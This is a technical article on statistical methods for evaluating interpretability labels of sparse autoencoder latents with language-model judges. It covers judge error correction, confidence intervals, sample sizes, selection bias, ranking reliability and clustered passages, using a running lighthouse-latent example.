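| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at grading one model's answers than the other's. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates could reverse the comparison and give a confidence interval that excluded the true value. In some of Fiedler's simulations, this shared correction was more biased than no correction. Comparing two latents with one set of error rates would carry the same risk if the judge applies one label less accurately than the other.

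Fiedler recommends reporting J and how much it varies before trusting any corrected figure. A low J makes the corrected figure less trustworthy, because the correction divides by J. But when a concept is rare, the corrected figure can be unreliable even if J is high. The lighthouse judge with a 1% false-positive rate has a J of 0.99, and its corrected recall is still unusable.

An alternative called PPI++ held up better in the simulations. It starts with the share of a human-labelled sample that contains the concept, then adjusts this share according to how the judge's answers on that sample differ from its answers on a much larger one:

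**estimate = human share + λ × (judge's share in the large sample − judge's share in the labelled sample)**

The method sets λ to minimize the variance. It does not divide by J, so a weak judge makes it less useful but not unstable. It helps little in estimating the lighthouse misses, because only about 4% of the non-firing passages that the judge accepts really mention a lighthouse, and the judge's labels therefore poorly predict the human labels. The best λ is about 0.04, and using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by only about 4%.

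### Second looks at the positives

It is usually better to remove the false positives than to estimate how many there are. Suppose the 1% judge labels 60,000 random non-firing passages. It will accept about 624, of which 24 actually mention a lighthouse. A person can read those 624, about a hundredth of the sample, and discard the 600 false positives, so that the judge's false-positive rate no longer affects the estimate.

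In the sample that used a classifier, the judge would accept about 56 of the 300 flagged passages and 10 of the 1,000 unflagged ones. Rereading all 66 takes very little time. If there is time for only a few, the 10 unflagged ones should come first because their weights are much larger.

A second language model could do the rereading, but the result depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If it also wrongly accepts 1% of passages without lighthouses, and its mistakes are independent, about 1,000 false misses would remain in the whole corpus, and recall would appear to be 44%. If it repeats half of the first model's mistakes, about 50,000 would remain and recall would appear to be 7%. Two models given the same vague label could easily share that many mistakes, since both might count a harbour beacon as a lighthouse.

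Rereading the passages that the first judge accepted does not recover the lighthouse passages it missed, so it makes sense to use a lenient first judge. A judge that missed no lighthouse passages but wrongly accepted 2% of the others would leave about 1,200 passages to reread instead of 624. Searching the rejected passages would be much slower, because lighthouse passages are even rarer there. If the judge missed 10% of all lighthouse passages, it would wrongly reject only two or three of the 60,000 passages.

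We could instead show the judge passages that people have already confirmed as hits and count how many it accepts. But the hits may be easier to recognise than the misses, because lighthouses are the main subject of 2,700 of the latent's 4,000 hits and only 300 of its misses. Suppose the judge accepts every hit but only 80% of the misses. After a person has removed the false positives, we would estimate 3,200 misses and a recall of about 56%, which is six points too high. That error is small compared with the one the false positives would have caused.

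## How many examples are needed

Even with the right sampling design and a perfect judge, an estimate varies from one sample to the next. For a rate near 50%, about 96 independent passages give a margin of error of ±10 percentage points at 95% confidence, and about 384 give ±5 points. These figures are for one latent with one label. Selecting or ranking latents by their scores takes more passages per latent, while estimating an average over many latents takes far fewer.

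### Intervals for one latent

The margins above come from the normal approximation, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n), where p̂ is the share of the n judged passages that contain the concept. As the recall examples showed, this formula can give an interval from 100% to 100% or an upper limit above 100%. This happens often in small samples. For example, a latent with a true precision of 95% gets a perfect score on ten passages 60% of the time.

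Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models whose true success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions per test, 95% confidence intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. This shortfall is larger for small samples and high rates. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, found that with fewer than 50 examples, such intervals often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less.

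The Wilson interval avoids most of these problems. For each possible true rate, it asks whether the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from that possible rate instead of from the observed share. If k of n passages contain the concept and z is 1.96, the limits are

**(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) ÷ (n + z²)**

The centre of the interval is the share we would get by adding about two passages with the concept and two without it to the sample. This pulls extreme results towards 50%.

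The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the rate at which a sample would contain k or more passages with the concept 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which a sample would contain k or fewer 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than necessary.

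This table gives both intervals for the lighthouse latent when a uniform sample of its firing passages happens to match its true precision of 40%.

| Firing passages judged | With a lighthouse | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 17% to 69% | 12% to 74% |
| 20 | 8 | 22% to 61% | 19% to 64% |
| 50 | 20 | 28% to 54% | 26% to 55% |
| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% | 30% to 50% |
| 400 | 160 | 35% to 45% | 35% to 45% |
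| 1,000 | 400 | 37% to 43% | 37% to 43% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for yes-or-no data. The exact interval is safer when someone needs guaranteed coverage.

Rates near 0% or 100% take fewer passages to estimate. Anglin calculated how many a 95% interval needs, using a simplified version of Wilson's formula:

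| True rate | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78 | 320 | 1,288 |
| 80% | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 90% | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 31 | 93 | 314 |

Since we don't know the rate in advance, it is safer to plan for 50%.

A perfect score on a small sample is compatible with a true rate well below 100%. If all n passages contain the concept, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on the true rate is 0.05^(1/n). Ten out of ten shows only that the rate exceeds 74%, and 20 out of 20 that it exceeds 86%. Showing that it exceeds 95% takes 59 out of 59, and 99% takes 299 out of 299. These limits require a uniform sample, so they don't apply to the 20 passages that activate the latent most strongly.

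These formulas treat every passage as an equal draw. For a stratified or reweighted sample, we can replace n with an effective sample size, the number of uniform draws that would give the same variance:

**effective n = p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ variance of the estimate**

For the lighthouse latent, 100 passages have an effective sample size of about 187 when spread evenly over the deciles, but only about 82 when spread evenly over the five equal-width activation intervals.

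### Which passages count

For precision, n is the number of firing passages, and for recall it is the number of passages that contain the concept. Suppose a latent had a recall of 90% and we wanted to estimate it to within 5 points. Anglin's table gives 145 concept passages, which at the lighthouse prevalence would take a uniform sample of about 181,000. (The earlier figure of 120,000 was for a recall near 50% and a margin of 10 points.)

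Yan and colleagues use the same way of counting to derive error bounds for several measures. For accuracy, the chance that the error exceeds the following margin is at most δ:

**√(ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2n))**

This bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size and any true rate. Because it is so general, a margin of 10 points at 95% confidence requires 185 passages instead of 96. Precision and recall are each accuracy on a subset of the sample, so n in their bounds is the size of that subset. The table applies the bounds to a uniform sample of the lighthouse corpus.

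| Measure | Passages that count towards n | Uniform sample for a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All | 185 |
| Precision | Firing | 185,000 |
| Recall | With the concept | 231,000 |
| Intersection over union | Firing, with the concept, or both | 132,000 |

Sampling directly from the passages where the latent fires brings the number of examples needed to estimate precision back down to 185. There is no such shortcut for recall. Estimating accuracy takes the smallest sample, but accuracy is nearly useless for a rare concept.

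AUROC has a similar bound, with n multiplied by both the share of passages that have the concept and the share that lack it. In the lighthouse corpus, AUROC would need about as many passages as recall does. But the bound can overstate how many examples are needed. When Yan and colleagues tested the output neurons of an image classifier, AUROC did much better than in their synthetic data. They suggest this is because those neurons separate their classes so well.

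They also simulated the neuron from the first section, which has a recall of 90% and a precision of 1.8% for a concept found in one input in a thousand. They drew 1,000 random datasets of each size and recorded the error within which 95% of the estimates fell. Recall and AUROC had much larger errors than precision and intersection over union. For a concept that occurred in 5% of inputs, precision and recall had similar errors.

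A dataset of 10,000 inputs contains about ten with the rare concept and 500 on which the neuron fires, so the standard error is about 9.5 percentage points for recall and 0.6 for precision. But the relative error is larger for precision, because 0.6 points is a third of a precision of 1.8%. The sample sizes differ this much partly because the rule makes the neuron fire on 5% of inputs. The lighthouse latent fires about as rarely as its concept occurs, so a uniform sample of the corpus would contain too few passages to estimate either measure well.

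F1 is not a simple proportion, so the Wilson and exact intervals don't apply to it. Anglin adds one imaginary example to each of the four cells of the table, resamples the data 2,000 times and uses the middle 95% of the F1 scores as the interval. In simulations with a prevalence of 10%, these intervals almost always had about the right coverage. Without the imaginary examples, coverage rarely reached 90% for samples of 30 to 100. At the lighthouse concept's prevalence, most uniform samples of that size would contain no concept passages, and the interval would depend almost entirely on the imaginary examples.

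### What published tests show about one latent

Most published tests use far fewer than 96 passages per latent. The table gives the limits for four designs discussed earlier, treating the passages as a uniform sample.

| Design | Passages that count | A perfect score shows more than | A score of one half is compatible with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAEBench* label test | 4 firing | 47% | 15% to 85% |
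| van der Ben and colleagues | 10 firing | 74% | 24% to 76% |
| Tian and colleagues | 10 generated | 74% | 24% to 76% |
| Paulo and colleagues | 100 firing | 97% | 40% to 60% |

Only the last of these can distinguish a latent with a precision of 40% from one with a precision of 70% reliably.

*C²R* (2026), which proposes a training method to reduce absorption, tests each latent by having a judge predict whether it will fire on each of 15 new passages. If the judge gets 12 right, the Wilson interval for its accuracy is 55% to 93%, so the label could be anything from nearly useless to excellent.

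### Choosing among many labels or latents

An interval for one latent's score assumes that the score did not influence whether we reported it. If we test many labels and keep the one with the highest score, we select for luck as well as quality.

Yan and colleagues calculate how many more passages that choice requires. If we want all C candidate labels to stay within the margin with 95% confidence, each can have only a 5% ÷ C chance of exceeding it, so δ in the formula becomes δ ÷ C. With 1,000 candidates, a 10-point margin takes 530 passages instead of 185. The number grows with the logarithm of C, so 20,000 candidates need only 680.

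With a margin of 10 points, the winning label can still be up to 20 points worse than the best candidate, because its score may be 10 points too high and the best candidate's 10 points too low. Guaranteeing a winner within 10 points of the best requires a margin of 5 points, which takes about 2,120 passages. These worst-case figures ignore the overlap between labels such as "lighthouses" and "lighthouses in Maine", whose scores would tend to rise and fall together.

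If we only want to know how good the best-scoring label is, a fresh sample needs far fewer passages. About 96 new ones are enough to estimate the label's precision to within 10 points, however many labels we compared.

The winning label may also change from sample to sample. Yan and colleagues resampled a set of test images 100 times and reran two automatic labelling methods for image classifiers on each resample. For neurons in ResNet-50, the most frequent label won 67% of runs on average with one method and 79% with the other. With the second method, the average was 91% for a different classifier and 28% for a third. Resampling measures how much the choice of label depends on the sample, but a stable label can still be wrong.

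Selecting latents causes the same problem as selecting labels. Suppose 10,000 latents all have a true recall of 90%, and we test each on ten concept passages. About 16 will fire on five or fewer. If we published those 16 as examples of latents that miss half of their concept, every example would be wrong, and on a second test those latents would fire on about nine of ten passages.

The same caution applies to the 82 latents, out of 1,347, that scored 5 or less on the ten texts Tian and colleagues generated for each. A latent with a true sensitivity of 50% would score 2 or less about 5% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 70% would score 5 or less about 15% of the time. Some of the 82 may therefore detect most texts like their own examples.

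Chance cannot explain the whole list, though. A latent with a true sensitivity of 50% scores 5 or less about 62% of the time, and we would expect about 9% of those scores to be 2 or less. The percentage is even lower for more sensitive latents. Only 82 latents scored 5 or less, so we would expect at most about seven latents with a true sensitivity of 50% or more to score 2 or less. In fact 23 latents did, so most of them must have a true sensitivity below 50% on the generated texts.

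We can therefore be fairly confident that many of these 23 latents are poor, but we don't know which ones. To identify them, we could retest all 82 on new texts. For all 82 intervals to be correct at once with 95% confidence and a 10-point margin, we would need about 294 texts per latent. For 1,000 latents, we would need about 411 texts per latent.

### Ranking latents

Comparing two latents takes more passages than measuring one, because both estimates have sampling error. If each estimate has a margin of error of 10 percentage points, the difference between them has a margin of about 14.

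Comparing two labels for the same latent takes fewer examples, because the judge can apply both labels to the same passages. Only the passages where the two answers differ affect the comparison. If the answers differ on 10% of 100 passages, the difference in precision has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, compared with about 14 for two separate samples of 100.

van der Ben and colleagues measured how well scores for whole groups of latents hold up when the passages change. They used 239 latents from Pythia-160M and 159 from Apertus-8B, a small and a larger language model. For each latent, they made five random draws of ten passages from the 100 that activated it most strongly. They then calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents:

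| Test | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Purity | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Detection | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.16 |

A value of 1 would mean that each latent got the same score every time it was scored. A value of 0 means that two scores for the same latent are no more alike than scores for two different latents, and estimates slightly below 0 mean the same in practice. By a common guideline, 0.75 is good reliability and anything below 0.5 is poor.

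The rankings were just as unstable. On the detection test for Pythia-160M, the ten best latents from one draw and the ten best from another shared about one latent on average, twice the overlap expected by chance. For Apertus-8B, the overlap was no better than chance. Ties probably explain part of this instability, because a test with ten firing and ten non-firing passages has few possible scores, so many latents must share the same one.

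### Would more passages fix the rankings?

More test passages would help only if the choice of passages caused the instability. In this experiment, each draw also produced a new label, so the changing labels could be the cause instead.

Other results in the same paper suggest that differences in the labels between draws were not the main cause of the low correlation for detection. When a different language model wrote the labels and the passages stayed the same, the intraclass correlation for detection was 0.75 in Pythia-160M and 0.85 in Apertus-8B. In Pythia-160M, labels from two language models had an average similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.89 for labels from two draws. The smaller differences between draws are therefore unlikely to explain a correlation of 0.18.

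All five draws produced nearly identical labels for one latent, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time.

Simulation, however, has a further problem that a larger sample may not solve. Its average score over all 239 latents in Pythia-160M was −0.12 in one draw and 0.52 in another. If the random choice of passages for each latent were the only cause, this average should vary by only a few hundredths, so something must have shifted the scores of many latents together. Average purity also changed a lot, from 0.30 to 0.62. The intraclass correlation counts these common shifts as instability, so it may understate how well simulation and purity rank latents within a single draw.

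Average detection scores stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, so for detection it is reasonable to estimate how many more passages would help. The Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from research on the reliability of exams, gives the factor m by which we must lengthen a test to raise its reliability from r to R:

**m = R(1 − r) ÷ (r(1 − R))**

Raising the intraclass correlation for Pythia-160M from 0.178 to 0.75 would take about 14 times as many passages per latent, or about 280 instead of 20. The 95% interval for the correlation, 0.126 to 0.232, gives a factor between 10 and 21. For Apertus-8B, the factor is about 39, or 780 passages, but the factor could be over 200. The formula gives no meaningful result for simulation and purity because their estimates are below zero.

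The formula describes the average of 14 draws, each with its own label. A researcher who tests one fixed label per latent would probably need fewer passages, because differences in label quality would then be part of the measurement rather than noise.

The number of examples needed also depends on how much the latents differ. Within each draw, detection scores for Pythia-160M had a standard deviation of about 0.06, little more than one changed answer would shift a score. With an intraclass correlation of 0.18, the stable differences between latents have a standard deviation of only about 0.02, so the test could barely distinguish them. A group with both excellent and useless labels would be much easier to rank with the same number of passages.

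van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat the random draw and report the intraclass correlation or the overlap between top-ranked latents before interpreting any differences in scores. They also point out that similar labels are not evidence of stable scores.

### Averages over many latents

A test that says little about each latent can still give an accurate average. If we draw m latents at random and judge n passages for each, the variance of the average score is

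**(B + W ÷ n) ÷ m**

where B is the variance of the true rates between latents, and W is the average variance of a single yes-or-no judgement for one latent. Judging more passages per latent reduces only the second term, while testing more latents reduces both.

Suppose the latents' true rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 20 points across latents. With 5,000 judgements, testing 500 latents on ten passages each estimates the average with a standard error of 1.0 point, while testing 50 latents on 100 passages each gives 2.9 points. The second design is worse for describing the autoencoder as a whole, though much better for describing any single latent it tests.

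Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity falls in larger autoencoders, and ten texts per latent are enough to support a finding about averages. For the Gemma Scope autoencoders with about a million latents, they had an average of about 485 usable latents per autoencoder. Scores for these latents averaged around 86%. Because scores must lie between 0% and 100%, their standard deviation can't be above 35 points, so the standard error of each autoencoder's average is at most 1.6 points. The gap of about 7 points between these autoencoders and the ones with 65,000 latents is too large to be due to chance.

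Detecting a smaller difference between autoencoders requires more latents. *C²R* tested 128 latents per autoencoder and reported that its training method did not significantly affect interpretability. If the latents varied as much as in the example above, the estimated difference between two autoencoders would have a margin of error of about 5 points. The method could therefore have raised or lowered the average by a few points without producing a significant result.

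### Passages from the same document

All these numbers are valid only if the passages are independent. Suppose the lighthouse latent fires five times on a web page about foghorns. If the first passage contains no lighthouse, the others probably don't either, so judging all five tells us little more than judging one.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. If each document supplies B passages and ρ is the correlation between judgements from the same document, the design effect is

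**1 + ρ(B − 1)**

and the effective sample size is the number of passages divided by this figure. For 100 passages from 20 documents, five from each, the results are:

| Correlation within a document | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 33 |
| 1 | 5 | 20 |

With few documents, the estimate of the variance is uncertain. Anglin corrects for this by multiplying the effective sample size by (1.96 ÷ t)², where t is the matching value from Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of documents minus one. For 20 documents, t is 2.09, so the 71 passages in the second row become about 63. If 40% of the 100 passages contained a lighthouse, using 63 instead of 100 as the sample size would widen the Wilson interval from 31%–50% to 29%–52%.

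Anglin tested the corrections on several simulated texts per person, with a within-person correlation of about 0.1. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, 95% intervals based on the effective sample size contained the true value 93.0% of the time. Adding the correction for a small number of people raised this to 94.7%. Bowyer and colleagues found that the ordinary Wilson interval performed poorly on grouped questions and that only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage, but they did not test a Wilson interval with an adjusted sample size.

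The ordinary interval is correct if we draw passages uniformly from all 10,000 on which the lighthouse latent fires and want only its precision on that corpus, even if some passages share a document. We need the correction if we choose documents first and then take several passages from each, or if we want to generalise to text outside the corpus. For example, in 10 million tokens of web text, the lighthouse latent would fire on about 310 passages. Judging all of them would give its exact precision on that text, but if they came from only 60 documents, the estimate for the web as a whole would be much more uncertain than if each passage came from a different document.

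Taking only one passage per document makes the sample independent, but it under-represents documents with many firing passages. Weighting each sampled passage by the number of firing passages in its document corrects this, though it increases the variance somewhat.

Generated texts are also not always independent of one another. Tian and colleagues asked for all ten texts in a single request, which produced more varied texts than separate requests did. Still, 28% of pairs of generated texts for the same latent shared a run of at least two tokens, compared with 18% of pairs of real examples. Ten generated texts may therefore provide slightly less information than ten independent ones, which would make the interval of 24% to 76% for a score of 5 too narrow.
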